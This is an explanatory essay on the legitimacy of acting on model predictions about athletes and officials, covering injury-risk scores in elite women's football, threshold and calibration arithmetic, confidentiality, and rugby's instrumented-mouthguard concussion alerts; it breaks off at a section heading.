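# When automated predictions may influence decisions about athletes and staff

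## How a model's output reaches a decision about a person in sport

Professional sport uses statistical and machine-learning models to assess people. Clubs estimate which players are likely to get injured, recruiters forecast how a signing would perform in a stronger league, medical staff receive alerts about blows to the head, and governing bodies rate referees. An output is whatever such a model produces about a person: a score, a ranking, an alert, a simulation result or a written recommendation. It may affect who plays, who gets a new contract and who keeps a job. The dispute over such outputs is about legitimacy, meaning what entitles a club or federation to act on a prediction about someone, which depends only partly on the prediction's accuracy.

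### From the sensor to the decision

A midfielder might train wearing a satellite-positioning (GPS) unit, a motion sensor and a heart-rate monitor, and wear a tracker at night to record her sleep. *Artificial intelligence and wearables in sport* (Alkasasbeh, Amawi and colleagues, 2026) lists all four among current monitoring devices. Cameras record her position and movements, and the club doctor's files list her earlier injuries. A model combines this data into a risk score, a number that estimates how likely an event is within a stated period, such as an injury in the next seven days. If the score passes a threshold, the value that triggers some action, her name turns red on a dashboard.

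*Toward autonomous artificial intelligence agents in sports science* (Dergaa, Barbaria and colleagues, 2026) describes present practice, in which a model's output changes nothing for an athlete until a sports scientist acts on it. The scientist has to log in, read the result, interpret it for the individual, decide what to do, tell others through a separate channel and make sure it happens on the field. A professional team may monitor 25 to 30 athletes a day this way, with different systems for different kinds of data. In the paper's example, 12 to 24 hours pass between a warning sign in a session and a change to training.

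Relevant information can get lost between the model and the decision. The coach may hear "she's red" without hearing how often red is wrong. The physiotherapist may know about a stomach bug that the model has no field for. Palermi, Pucciatti and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Sports Medicine*, divide the decision to let an injured athlete return into estimating the risk, interpreting the estimate for this athlete in this sport, and deciding together under uncertainty. They see a role for the model mainly in the estimate.

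People who didn't request the score can also see it. A diagram in *Player Data*, a briefing by the world footballers' union FIFPRO, includes medical care, prediction, scouting and contracts among the uses of player data. Data increasingly comes up in football contract negotiations, according to City AM's *Football's data wars takes another turn*. A score requested for a training session may therefore still be on file months later, when the sporting director decides what contract to offer. Some collective agreements, which are binding contracts between employers and a union, limit the use of player data in contract negotiations.

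It is harder to establish how much outputs influence decisions. Düking, Forster and colleagues (2025) surveyed 130 coaches in 14 countries for *Global Insights on Wearable Technology Adoption by Coaches*. All of them used wearable devices to tailor training, and they rated the devices' influence on their decisions at 4.5 on a scale from 1 to 7. But nearly half coached triathlon and only one coached football, the researchers recruited partly through their own contacts, and coaches may misjudge what influences them. The rating is fair evidence that wearables have some influence on training plans, but almost no evidence about their influence on selection or contracts.

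### What a decision costs, and how much of it the output makes

The decisions below run roughly from the easiest to undo to the hardest.

| Decision | Can anyone undo it? | Whom it mainly serves |
|---|---|---|
| Rest for a day | Yes, at the next session | The athlete, and a team that wants the athlete fit |
| Removal from a match | Not for that match | The athlete's health, sometimes against the athlete's wishes |
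| Leaving out an athlete, or a referee, for one fixture | Usually at the next fixture | The team or the competition |
| A lower contract offer | At the next negotiation, if there is one | The club |
| Release of a player, or dismissal of a coach or referee | Only if someone else hires the person | The employer |
| A ban | On appeal, but lost seasons do not come back | Other competitors and the sport |

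The order is rough because timing matters. A day's rest on the eve of an Olympic trial can set an athlete back four years. Still, as the stakes rise, the benefit tends to shift from the athlete to the club. If a false alarm keeps the midfielder out of one session, she loses a little, but the precaution was for her sake. If the same false alarm lowers her contract offer, the club saves money at her expense. The lower offer is an adverse decision, meaning one that leaves the person worse off, and it calls for better evidence than a rest day does.

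An output can influence any of these decisions to three degrees. It informs the decision if the coach is free to ignore the red flag. It triggers a review if club rules require the doctor to examine the midfielder before she trains again. It determines the decision if the system takes her off the training list without anyone's approval. *Ethical Bias in AI-Driven Injury Prediction in Sport* (2025), a review of 24 studies, favours guidelines under which a flag leads to medical evaluation rather than automatic benching.

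Using model outputs to make decisions without human approval is still mostly a proposal in training and medicine. Dergaa and colleagues found no peer-reviewed research on fully autonomous agents in sports science as of April 2026. They describe a hypothetical agent that would detect a weak heart-rate response during hard intervals, reduce the intensity of the remaining ones and notify the coach at the same time. They also insist that qualified practitioners keep final authority, which is hard to reconcile with a coach learning of the change only as it takes effect. Acting before the coach can object is probably harmless for a few intervals, but it would not be for team selection.

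A model's actual influence on a decision can differ from its official influence. If a doctor approves every red flag, the review is only a formality. A scout who watches only the top fifty names on a ranked list is relying on the ranking alone to rule out everyone else. One reason this happens is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice when other evidence should have led people to reject it. Researchers have tested this bias in experiments.

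### How a prediction can be wrong

An example from outside sport shows how the measures of error differ. An insurer covers 1,000 boilers, of which 20 will break down this winter. The base rate, how often the event happens in the whole group, is 2%. A model flags 16 of the 20 boilers that will break down and 98 of the 980 that will not, for a total of 114. Its sensitivity, the share of events that it flags, is 16/20, or 80%. Its specificity, the share of non-events that it leaves unflagged, is 882/980, or 90%.

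Both figures look respectable. The engineer standing in front of a flagged boiler needs a different one, the positive predictive value: the share of flagged cases in which the event does happen. Here it is 16/114, or 14%. Six out of seven flagged boilers would have run all winter. In general,

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) / [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)].

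With a base rate of 20% and the same sensitivity and specificity, the positive predictive value rises from 14% to 67%. The increase comes entirely from breakdowns being more common, since the model is no better than before.

The insurer can also move the threshold. With a stricter one, the model might flag 8 of the failing boilers and only 10 of the sound ones, so that 44% of flags are right, but 12 breakdowns would go unflagged instead of 4. The better choice depends on the cost of a visit and the harm of leaving a house cold, and the model includes neither. *Explainable temporal deep learning for athlete-independent classification of injury-labeled days*, a 2026 study of distance runners, had both problems. At the real base rate, the precision of its flags (another name for positive predictive value) was too low for them to be used directly to restrict anyone's training or selection. The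 researchers also could not identify a best threshold, because they had no data on what interventions achieve or on the consequences of each kind of error.

A model is calibrated when its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. Of the boilers it scores at 10%, about one in ten should fail. A model can rank boilers well and still be poorly calibrated, for instance if it triples every probability. This error matters little to an insurer who wants a list of the fifty worst boilers, but it matters a great deal to a club that multiplies an injury probability by a salary.

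External validation means testing a model on people, teams or seasons other than those its developers used to build it. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool that the software company Epic sold to hospitals for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic claimed an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but an independent study in 2021 found 0.63. (AUC is the chance that a model scores a random true case above a random non-case; guessing gives 0.5.) The paper also describes a tool for pre-trial decisions in American courts. In some places that used it, violent reoffending was less than a tenth as common as in the tool's original data, so its thresholds led courts to detain too many people. Similarly, an injury model built in another league may predict less accurately than its seller claims, and its thresholds may flag too many players if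 injuries are less common at the club that buys it.

If a club rests a midfielder whom a model has flagged as an injury risk and she stays healthy, nobody can tell from her case alone whether the flag was a false alarm or the rest prevented an injury.

### Why sport is a special workplace

Athletes have little time to contest a decision, and an appeal that takes eighteen months can outlast the contract it is about. FIFPRO's *Men's football global report 2016* (2019) drew on about 14,000 players in 54 countries and put the average contract at just under two years. For women, FIFPRO (2025) surveyed 407 national-team players from 41 countries; 33% had contracts of a year or less and 22% had none, according to Cyprus Mail's *Most women's national team players earn less than 20000 a year* (2025). Career lengths are harder to establish. Sports Litigation Alert's *Stop saying the average NFL career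 is about three years* disputes that figure, partly because the players' union counted draftees who had not yet had a chance to play as having careers of zero seasons. The league's figure was 6.0 years, but only for rookies who made an opening-day roster.

Sports clubs hold their athletes' sleep records, heart data and injury histories, as few other employers do, and the doctor who reads them usually works for the club. Power is also concentrated, since a national team has one selector and a referee who falls out with the body that appoints referees has few other places to work. A footballer can try another club, but *Ethical Bias in AI-Driven Injury Prediction in Sport* warns that a "high risk" label may persist in records and influence later contracts or insurance. The label can also be self-fulfilling, because the player gets fewer chances and the resulting thin record seems to confirm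 the score.

Consent protects people less in sport than it might elsewhere. *Athlete data sovereignty*, a 2025 article on law and policy, describes voluntariness in elite sport as "largely symbolic", since people who depend on the employer can rarely refuse. In the survey for FIFPRO's *Player Data*, players used a scale from 1 to 10 to rate the importance of controlling access to their performance data at 7.04 and their ability to prevent its collection at 4.70. Only 119 players completed the survey, and 4.70 is not far below the midpoint, which suggests doubt more than helplessness.

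### Two starting positions

One position is that coaches have always used discretion and a model is one more input. Coaching has long relied on experience and intuition, according to *A qualitative examination of the evolving role of sports technology* (2025), and coaches now turn data into decisions as well. A coach can drop a player on a hunch without a validation study, so it would be odd to require one just because he looked at a model's output, especially since hunches have error rates too and hardly anyone measures them. This position has philosophical support in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, where Stone and Mittelstadt (2024) assume that a company's lawful power to hire and fire needs no new justification merely because it uses software in the process.

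On the opposing view, a score about a person's body or future needs its own justification. Wang and colleagues go furthest, and would treat any system that uses machine learning to predict a person's future and then decides about that person based on the prediction as illegitimate by default, until its developer shows how it avoids a list of recurring flaws. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023), in *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, reject the reply that human minds are black boxes too. They argue that institutions demand reasons and allow appeals because people are inscrutable and biased, and that automation can remove those protections.

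In their example, a coach who picks runners by the colour of their sneakers may be consistent, but the choice is arbitrary because colour has no bearing on speed. Suppose, though, that the only supplier makes its large sizes in blue, and runners with large feet happen to be faster. Colour then predicts speed, but it could stop doing so once a second supplier sells large sizes in other colours.

The comparison with institutions fits some decisions in sport better than others. A head coach choosing a team comes close to deciding alone, whereas a federation that grades all its referees is a bureaucracy. Stone and Mittelstadt offer a more useful test, which is that a new justification is needed when the parties change or when the power itself changes. A coach who checks how far a player ran on Tuesday changes neither. A vendor who sets the injury threshold for twenty clubs is a new party. A club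 that can estimate the financial risk of a player's knee three years ahead has a new power, and the discretion clubs have traditionally had is a weak justification for it.

### Five questions for every case

Validity is how well the output predicts what the decision is about, for people like the one concerned. In *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, Coston and Kawakami (2022) make validity central to whether anyone should build such a tool at all. A model that predicts missed matches quite well may still be a poor guide to a player's worth. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan also ask how accurate a prediction must be to justify its use, but they don't give a number.

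When a model's output triggers action at a set value, it matters who chose that value and whose losses they counted. Palermi and colleagues point out that models do not define acceptable risk, so a person has to. A player in the last year of a contract may choose a different value than the club would.

Human review means that a person examines a model's output before it takes effect and has the information, time and authority to reject it. A sports scientist with thirty dashboards to check in a morning may not have the time, and a junior analyst may not have the authority.

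Challenge concerns what the athlete, coach or referee can see, correct and contest. Wang and colleagues cite a Dutch welfare-fraud algorithm that led to false accusations against 30,000 parents, often based on incorrect data, and the parents had no recourse. An athlete whose injury file contains an error needs to find out about it before the transfer window closes.

Accountability means naming the person or body responsible for the result, and saying what they owe the athlete or official if the decision was wrong. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan observe that software can spread responsibility until a decision seems to be nobody's. In a club, the vendor can say that the doctor was responsible, and the doctor can say that they relied on the score.

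## Injury-risk scores in elite football

An injury model is trained on a table in which each row is one player on one day. The columns hold what the club recorded, such as how far she ran and how sore she felt, and a final column shows whether an injury followed. The model learns which patterns in the other columns are associated with injury. Clubs rarely publish such tables, so several studies from 2026 rely on the same public one, SoccerMon, which covers two teams from Norway's top women's division in 2020 and 2021.

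### From daily records to a risk score

*Time-to-Injury Forecasting in Elite Female Football* (Catterall, Midoglu and Lynch, 2026) used data from one of the two teams. The players wore GPS units and heart-rate monitors in training. They also reported their sleep, soreness, stress, mood and readiness, and rated how hard each session was. The researchers took the injury data from the team's injury reports, which are not public, because they expected these to be less noisy than the players' own entries. The final dataset had 37 players, 4,449 player-days and 43 injuries, of which 24 were acute and 19 came from overuse.

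The researchers first removed readings that looked like sensor errors, such as running speeds above 32 km/h and sessions longer than 200 minutes. Then they built features, the model's input columns. Many of these summarise training load, which is the player's effort rating multiplied by the session's length in minutes, so an hour rated 7 counts as 420. One feature averages the load over the past 7 days and another adds it up over the past 28. The ratio of short-term to long-term load shows whether a player has suddenly started training harder. *Injury Prediction and Risk Modelling in Team Sports*, a 2026 review, describes this ratio as widely used. The researchers also added two features of their own, a running count of each player's injuries and the share of questionnaires she had left blank in the past week. The prepared data had 39 features.

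For 15 of the 37 players, about half the training-day data was missing. The researchers tried three ways of filling the gaps: the player's own median, a straight line between the values on either side of the gap, and a formula of their own that kept her position relative to her teammates over the previous two weeks. If she had usually been sorer than her teammates, the formula gave her a value that kept her so.

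DeepHit, the model they tested, is a neural network for survival analysis, the statistics of how long it takes until something happens. It used data from the past 21 days to estimate how a player's injury risk would develop over the next seven, whereas an ordinary classifier estimates whether she will get injured tomorrow. DeepHit can also learn from players who stayed healthy until the records stopped, although nobody knows when their next injury came. The researchers trained it on the first 80% of the records by date and tested it on the rest, which is close to how a club would use it.

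Three simpler models were trained for comparison to predict injuries one day ahead. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, raised no false alarms but caught only 36.4% of the injuries. XGBoost, which builds its trees one after another to correct earlier errors, was also right every time it flagged a player, but caught only 27.3%. Logistic regression, which adds up weighted features, caught 83.3%, but only 3.7% of its flags were right, or about one in 27. The perfect precision of the first two models is less impressive than it looks because it probably comes from only a handful of flags. Their catch rates match 4 and 3 injuries out of 11.

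### What a concordance index of 0.762 measures

DeepHit reached a concordance index of 0.762. To calculate this index, take every pair of player-days in which an injury is known to have followed one sooner than the other, and count how often the model gave the higher risk to the one with the earlier injury:

concordance index = (correctly ordered pairs + half of the ties) / all comparable pairs.

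DeepHit ordered about 76 pairs in 100 correctly, which the researchers round up to "nearly 80%". Guessing would order about 50 correctly.

The formula does not use the size of the predicted risks, so a high index is not evidence of good calibration. The index is useful to a physiotherapist who has time to see five players and needs to choose which five, but it does not show how likely any of them is to get injured.

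In *Prioritizing next-day readiness decline in elite female soccer*, Long, Li and Zhang (2026) used SoccerMon to predict drops in how ready players said they felt. Recalibrating the model's probabilities reduced their average squared error from 0.192 to 0.146 without changing the ranking. If staff had reviewed the 20% of player-days with the highest scores, they would have caught 46% of the drops, and about 53% of the flags would have been right. But readiness dropped after roughly 23% of the days in the test, whereas the DeepHit data has one injury per hundred player-days, so if a model ranked injuries just as well, far more of its flags would be wrong.

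Catterall and colleagues scored DeepHit and the simpler models on different measures, so the results don't support their claim that DeepHit did better. The simpler models had AUCs between 0.758 and 0.876 for the next day, while DeepHit had a concordance index for the coming week. If these numbers could be compared, XGBoost, one of the simpler models, would be ahead. DeepHit's index also depended heavily on how the researchers filled gaps in the data. It was 0.660 with straight lines between known values and 0.762 with their own formula. They appear to have chosen the formula after seeing how each version did on the test data, so the index would probably be lower for a new season.

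The model's accuracy also varied widely between players. In a separate test, the researchers trained the model on everyone except one player, predicted her injuries, and repeated this for each player. The index was 0.974 for one player, but the model did poorly for players whose data was sparse or whose training differed from that of their teammates. If a club quotes a single accuracy figure to its whole squad, each player therefore learns little about how reliable her own score is.

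The researchers also applied SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among the features behind it, to the player for whom the model worked best. Her predicted risk had twice peaked before an injury, and the main contributors were stress, a lot of fast running, low mood and poor sleep. Coaches could act on a list like that, but it shows what contributed to the model's prediction, which may not be what caused her injury.

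Blank questionnaires were a key predictor of injury across the squad. Catterall and colleagues suggest that players may withhold answers when they feel an injury coming, or that those who skip questionnaires are also careless about recovery. Either way, a player can change her score by how she fills in the questionnaire. Once she learns that a red flag can keep her out of a match, she has a reason to report that she slept well even when she didn't.

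### How well the results hold up

In *When Minute-Resolution Monitoring Meets Session-Level Injury Labels*, Chatzidimitriou and Tserpes (2026) used the 2020 season of SoccerMon to test whether a model could separate sessions with a same-day injury report from sessions without one. The models used sensor data from only the first 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 or 60 minutes of a session, and the paper calls these cut-offs landmarks. They tested every model only on players who were not in its training data.

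The AUC for logistic regression rose from 0.499 at 10 minutes to 0.607 at 30, then fell to 0.367 at 60, which is worse than guessing. The best AUC with sensor data alone was 0.692 at 30 minutes, from TabPFN, a model pretrained for small tables. The choice of weighting mattered about as much as the choice of model. Giving every player equal weight, instead of every session, raised the AUC for logistic regression from 0.557 to 0.746 at 20 minutes.

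Such swings are unsurprising because all 22 injury-linked sessions came from five players. Having 380,193 minutes of recordings does not help much, since the number of injured players is still five. The researchers also did not know when in a session an injury had happened, so a change in running at minute 30 might be a warning sign or a player already limping. They say explicitly that their work is not a deployable injury-warning system.

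All five players belonged to the other SoccerMon team. Because Chatzidimitriou and Tserpes relied on the players' own reports, they found no injury-linked sessions in 2020 for the team that Catterall and colleagues studied. That team's records list 43 injuries over two seasons. The different periods and the sessions that Chatzidimitriou and Tserpes left out explain part of the gap. Still, a model trained on the players' reports would have learned that players on this team were rarely injured.

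Liu and Li (2026), in *Within-player load-wellness monitoring and lower-limb pain in elite female football*, tested an idea behind many of these models, that unusually hard training is riskier when a player is also unusually sore. When they compared each player with her own average over the study's two seasons, they found an association in the opposite direction to the one they expected (an odds ratio of 0.63, where 1 means no association). The association disappeared when they used only the data that staff would have had on the day (an odds ratio of 0.97). One player accounted for 45 of the 92 pain episodes, and a model trained on such data may mostly learn to identify that player.

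SoccerMon is small, but the wider literature has similar problems. Chatzidimitriou and Tserpes cite four reviews for the same faults: few injuries, varying definitions of injury and weak validation. The reviews include *Just how confident can we be in predicting sports injuries?* by Bullock and colleagues (2022) and one by Aslani and colleagues (2026). Reported accuracy also varies widely. According to Catterall and colleagues, the average AUC in *Machine learning approaches to injury risk prediction in sport*, a review by Leckey, van Dyk and colleagues (2025), is 0.69. Palermi and colleagues give a typical range of 0.70 to 0.85, which looks optimistic by comparison. *Machine learning applications in sport*, a 2026 review, cites a range of 0.52 to 0.87 across 11 papers, and 0.61 for a study of 88 professional footballers.

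Some of the confidence in injury-risk models comes from research on associations rather than on prediction. *Injury Prediction and Risk Modelling in Team Sports* describes a consistent association between training load and injury risk in many groups of athletes, but a real association can still be too weak to predict which player will be injured next week.

Results from a single club can look much better. *Machine Learning-Based Prediction of Muscle Injury Risk in Professional Football*, a 2025 study, followed 96 men at one club over four seasons and reported an area under the precision-recall curve of 83%. This measure summarises the share of flags that are correct as the threshold for flagging a player changes, and depends heavily on how common injuries are in the data. Another club that wants to buy such a model needs to know how well it predicts injuries in players whose data was not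 used to build it.

Lima, Collings and colleagues (2026) ran that kind of test in *Can Field-Based Screening Predict ACL Injury Risk in Women Footballers?* Their group had earlier built a model to predict ruptures of the knee's anterior cruciate ligament from a jump test, the knee's movement during hops, and whether the player had ruptured the ligament before. Its AUC was 0.78 in the original group of Australian Rules and soccer players. The researchers then tested 320 new players before the season and followed them for 18 months, during which 10 had a rupture. The AUC fell to 0.67. Because there were so few ruptures, the uncertainty range was wide, from 0.49 to 0.82. It included 0.5, the AUC expected by chance, so the researchers could not rule out that the model did no better than chance.

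The model also overestimated the risk. In the original group, an earlier rupture multiplied the odds of a new one by 8.4, but in the new group it made no clear difference. An updated model built on both groups did somewhat better, with a corrected AUC of 0.72, but its estimates for individuals remained unstable. Lima and colleagues conclude that tests like these can identify groups at higher risk but are not yet suitable for precise individual predictions. They also cite a finding that 98% of sports injury prediction models have a high risk of bias.

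In a 2026 paper in *BMC Sports Science, Medicine and Rehabilitation*, summarised by Yesil (2026) in *AI Injury Prediction Fails Outside Initial Sport*, researchers trained a model on 73 competitive runners with 551 injuries and applied it unchanged to 50 elite women footballers. The model mostly ranked the footballers by their previous injuries. Its AUC of 0.768 looked good, and was about the same as DeepHit's concordance index, but previous injuries alone gave 0.815 and training load alone gave 0.608. Variation in load was associated with injuries among the runners but not among the footballers.

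"Fails" is therefore a little strong for the model's ranking, but fair for what the model was supposed to add. Its probabilities were worse than its ranking, since only 37% as many injuries happened as it predicted. The football data was public and covered 50 players, as SoccerMon does, so the datasets may be the same and this may not be independent evidence. The result still raises the question of whether DeepHit's figure of 0.762 reflects how a player's body is coping with this week's training or largely her medical history, because DeepHit also used a count of past injuries and gave it a lot of weight. A coach deciding whether to rest her today needs a model that tracks her response to training.

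### A thousand player-weeks

A squad of 25 players has 1,000 player-weeks over 40 weeks. Suppose players get injured in 5% of those weeks, or 50 of them, and a model has a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 80%. It flags 35 of the 50 weeks with an injury and 190 (20%) of the 950 weeks without one. Of the 225 flags, 35 are correct, so the positive predictive value is about 16%.

On average, the coach sees five or six red names every Monday, and about one of those players gets injured that week. The flags are informative, since a flagged player's risk is about 16%, compared with about 2% for an unflagged player (15 injuries in 775 player-weeks). But about five out of six flagged players are not injured that week, so "red" does not mean "about to get injured".

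The club can change the threshold. The figures below, like those above, are invented and describe a rather good model, with an AUC of at least 0.80.

| Threshold | Injuries flagged | Injuries missed | False alarms | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict (sensitivity 40%, specificity 94%) | 20 | 30 | 57 | 26% |
| Middle (sensitivity 70%, specificity 80%) | 35 | 15 | 190 | 16% |
| Loose (sensitivity 90%, specificity 50%) | 45 | 5 | 475 | 9% |

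Moving from the strict to the middle threshold catches 15 more injuries but adds 133 false alarms, or about nine for each additional injury caught. Moving from the middle to the loose threshold adds more than 28 false alarms for each additional injury caught.

False alarms and missed injuries harm different people, so accuracy figures can't settle where to set the threshold for flagging a player. If a false alarm keeps a player out of a match, she may lose an appearance bonus and her place in the team, while her replacement gains and a club with a deep squad loses little. If the model misses an injury, the player suffers the pain and perhaps a damaged career, and the club pays her wages while she can't play. A club with good substitutes therefore has reason to prefer a loose threshold, which flags more players, while a player fighting for her place may prefer a strict one. She might also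 want a loose one if her contract is about to end and a torn ligament would leave her without an income.

Injury-risk scores can help show when acting on a weak flag makes sense. Suppose 16% of flags are followed by an injury, an injury keeps a player out for 20 days, and a lighter session prevents a quarter of the injuries that would otherwise follow a flag. The expected saving per flag is 16% × 25% × 20 days, or about 0.8 days. A player loses much less than that by skipping the last half-hour of sprints, so the club should lighten her session even though about five flags in six are false. Keeping her out of a match and the two training days before it would lose more time than it saves. The calculation depends on the 25% figure, which is the one clubs are least likely to know.

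The case for injury scores is strongest when the protective measure takes little effort and is easy to reverse, because many false alarms are then acceptable. A ten-minute talk with the physiotherapist takes even less effort, and may turn up a reason for the flag that the model has no data on. Some measures, though, are so easy to provide that they need no model. Liu and Li note that exercise programmes can reduce injuries in women's football, while no threshold based on monitoring has comparable evidence behind it. If a warm-up routine works, the club can give it to the whole squad. A score is useful for measures that are too demanding to apply to everyone, but not too demanding to apply to all flagged players when most of them don't need it.

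Acting on the flags also distorts the data used to judge the model. Suppose the club rests everyone flagged at the middle threshold, and rest prevents 14 of the 35 injuries. The records will show 21 injuries in 225 flagged weeks, so the share of correct flags will appear to drop from 16% to 9%. If the club retrains the model on these records, the model will underestimate the risk to sore, heavily loaded players. It may then stop flagging the players whom rest was protecting.

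An enthusiast can misread the same records the other way, by overestimating how many injuries the staff prevented. Of the 204 flagged weeks that ended without an injury, the staff prevented one in 14, though they may feel that they did so in all 204. The other 190 would have ended without an injury anyway, and the records don't show which weeks were which.

To get around this, a club has to record every change it makes because of a flag. Such information is easily lost. In SoccerMon, according to Liu and Li, the load on a day without a recorded session is zero, whether the player rested or just didn't report her training. For mild measures such as a shorter session, and with the players' agreement, a club could also choose at random which flagged players get them. After a season or two, it could estimate the effect of the shorter sessions, which it can't do from the flags alone.

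### Why next week's score cannot support a three-year contract

A weekly score depends heavily on things that change within days. A player who slept badly and trained hard may be red on Monday and green the following Monday. Catterall and colleagues tried to extend their simpler models' predictions from one day ahead to as many as 14, but performance dropped so much that they abandoned the attempt. They list predictions beyond one week as future work for DeepHit, while a decision on a three-year contract would need a prediction covering about 156 weeks.

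Compounding a player's weekly injury risk over a season or longer doesn't help a club decide what contract to offer her. If the weeks are independent, a player with a 5% risk every week has an 87% chance of at least one injury in a 40-week season, and a player with a 16% risk has a chance above 99%. Over three years almost everybody gets injured at either rate, so the difference between a red and a green player almost disappears. A club negotiating a contract wants to know how many matches she will miss and how well she will play in the others. That depends on how serious her injuries are, how well she recovers and how hard the club trains her, so a low offer based on injury risk partly penalises her for the club's own decisions.

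In their knee study, Lima and colleagues followed players for 18 months after a single test, which is closer to the length of a contract, but they do not trust the model's estimates for individuals. Poor calibration would do the most harm in contract decisions. If a club had used the runners' model to deduct the expected cost of injuries from the footballers' wages, the deductions would have been 2.7 times too large, because the model predicted 2.7 times as many injuries as happened.

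Previous injuries do predict later ones, though the reversal in the knee study shows that even this predictor can fail. This supports considering a player's medical history before signing her, through a medical examination and a long-term model with its own validation. It doesn't justify using a score made for Monday's training to decide on her contract in May. Palermi and colleagues list contracts, team selection and training among the decisions in which clubs could misuse risk scores.

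### Who decides how much risk is too much

Developers often describe injury models as "decision support". In July, the University of Bonn (2026) announced a study of FC Barcelona's women's team with that phrase in its title. The phrase leaves unclear whose decision the model supports and who decides what level of risk is acceptable.

A framework from sports medicine helps here. Ian Shrier, a Canadian sports physician, published it in 2015 for decisions about returning to play after an injury, under the name StARRT, for Strategic Assessment of Risk and Risk Tolerance. It has three steps:

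1. Assess the health of the tissue, from symptoms, examination, scans and medical history.
2. Assess the stress that the activity will put on it, which depends on the sport, the position and the level of play.
3. Assess how much risk is tolerable for this athlete at this time.

If the risk assessed in the first two steps is higher than the tolerance set in the third, the athlete does not play. An athlete with a knee injury might therefore be cleared for a cup final but not for a friendly, even if the medical facts are identical.

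Setting an injury model's threshold belongs to the third step. If a vendor's dashboard turns red when predicted injury risk reaches 15%, someone at the vendor has chosen how much risk is acceptable for players they have never met. The club may keep that default for years without realizing that it reflects a judgment about acceptable risk.

Shrier's framework lists pressure from the athlete and others, conflicts of interest and fear of litigation among the factors that can change how much risk a decision-maker will tolerate. This is realistic, but some of these factors explain a decision without justifying it. If a doctor clears a player because the manager shouted, the shouting has raised the doctor's tolerance for risk, but it is not an acceptable reason to clear the player.

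It seems fairest to let the person who bears the risk decide, as far as possible. An adult player who understands that her risk of injury this week is about 16% and not 5% can reasonably choose to play in a World Cup qualifier. A player's choice has limits, because she may be under age or the injury may affect her judgement, as a blow to the head can. For that reason, rugby does not let players decide how to respond to its mouthguard alerts. The club can also be more careful than the player and shorten her training against her wishes, but it has a much weaker case for playing her when she thinks the risk is too high. For routine flags, the club, its medical staff and the players' representatives could agree on a threshold before the season, when nobody yet knows which players it will keep out of which matches.

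The team doctor owes the player care and confidentiality as a patient, but the club pays the doctor's salary and wants to know who can play on Saturday. The doctor's duties to the player and the club are usually compatible, since both want the player healthy. They conflict when the club wants an injured player on the field, when a player tells the doctor about a symptom she is hiding from the coach, or when the sporting director asks whether a player's knee will last three years.

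When a coach asks whether a player can play on Saturday, doctors customarily say only that she is available, unavailable or limited to light training, and keep the diagnosis to themselves. Risk scores can weaken this confidentiality. The sports scientists often keep them on a dashboard that the coach can open, and people don't think of them as medical records. But if a score mostly reflects previous injuries, as it did when the runners' model was applied to footballers, a coach who sees that a player is always marked red learns something about her medical history without asking the doctor.

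A club can prevent much of this by treating the score as medical information. The doctor, the physiotherapist and the player see the score, and the player can correct the injury history behind it. The coach hears only what the player can do in training. If the sporting director wants a medical opinion for a new contract, a doctor who doesn't treat the player can examine her, with her consent, and give her and the club the same report.

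## Head-impact alerts in rugby union

In elite men's rugby union, about 20% of the concussions diagnosed after a match go unnoticed on the field, according to *Head Kinematics Associated with Off-Field Head Injury Assessment (HIA1) Events* (Allan, Tooby and colleagues, 2024). Since January 2024, elite players have therefore worn mouthguards with motion sensors, which alert a doctor beside the pitch after a very hard impact. Unlike an injury-risk score for the coming week, the alert is a guess that an impact that has just happened may have injured the player's brain. A player can be taken out of a match within a minute because of it.

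### The mouthguard and the Head Injury Assessment

An accelerometer in the mouthguard measures how abruptly the head speeds up or slows down, in multiples of gravity (g). A gyroscope measures the head's rotation, from which software calculates rotational acceleration in radians per second squared (rad/s²). When the accelerometer reading passes 8 g, the device saves the data from 10 milliseconds before that moment to 40 milliseconds after it. The American company Prevent Biometrics makes the mouthguards. Its chief science officer, Adam Bartsch, told The Washington Post (2024) that children on a trampoline reach about 8 g and a sledgehammer blow to a helmeted head about 60 g. If an impact passes the set limits, the doctor's tablet turns red and shows the player's team and number.

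World Rugby, the sport's governing body, sets accuracy standards in its *Instrumented Mouthguards Specification*. In the laboratory, at least 80% of a device's measurements must have an error below 20%, so a device can pass even if it sometimes reads a 75 g impact as 62 g or 88 g. On the field, at least 90% of the events a device records must match an impact visible on video, and it must detect at least 80% of direct head impacts. These standards do not cover whether the player has a concussion.

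To find that out, doctors use the Head Injury Assessment (HIA), which is older than the mouthguards. World Rugby's *HIA Procedures, Frequently Asked Questions* describes three stages:

1. HIA1 takes place during the match. A player with a clear sign of concussion, such as abnormal eye movements after a blow, goes off for good. If the case is unclear, the player goes to the medical room for a 12-minute check of symptoms, memory and balance, and a temporary replacement comes on.
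2. HIA2 is a fuller examination later the same day.
3. HIA3 follows 36 to 48 hours after the injury and includes a computer test of mental function.

Only normal results at both HIA2 and HIA3 rule out a concussion, so a player who passes HIA1 and goes back on may still have one.

The team doctor usually carries out HIA1 while a match-day doctor observes. The rules favour caution. The match-day doctor can take a player off against the team doctor's wishes, but only after discussing it at length. Once the team's medical staff have asked for an HIA1, nobody on the team can cancel it, and doctors treat a player who won't cooperate as concussed. A team doctor who wants to overrule an abnormal result has to consult the match-day doctor and record a reason. This caution makes sense because an unnecessary check takes a player off for 12 minutes, while a missed concussion exposes an injured brain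 to the next tackle. One weakness is that each competition decides whether its match-day doctor has to be independent, and what "independent" means.

Players can also game the examination that follows an alert, which makes the alert less useful. According to World Rugby's *Concussion Working Group Update* (2025), some players had learned the word lists for the memory test and were making multiple guesses from them. World Rugby changed the lists and limited players to ten guesses.

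### From the first alerts to flashing mouthguards

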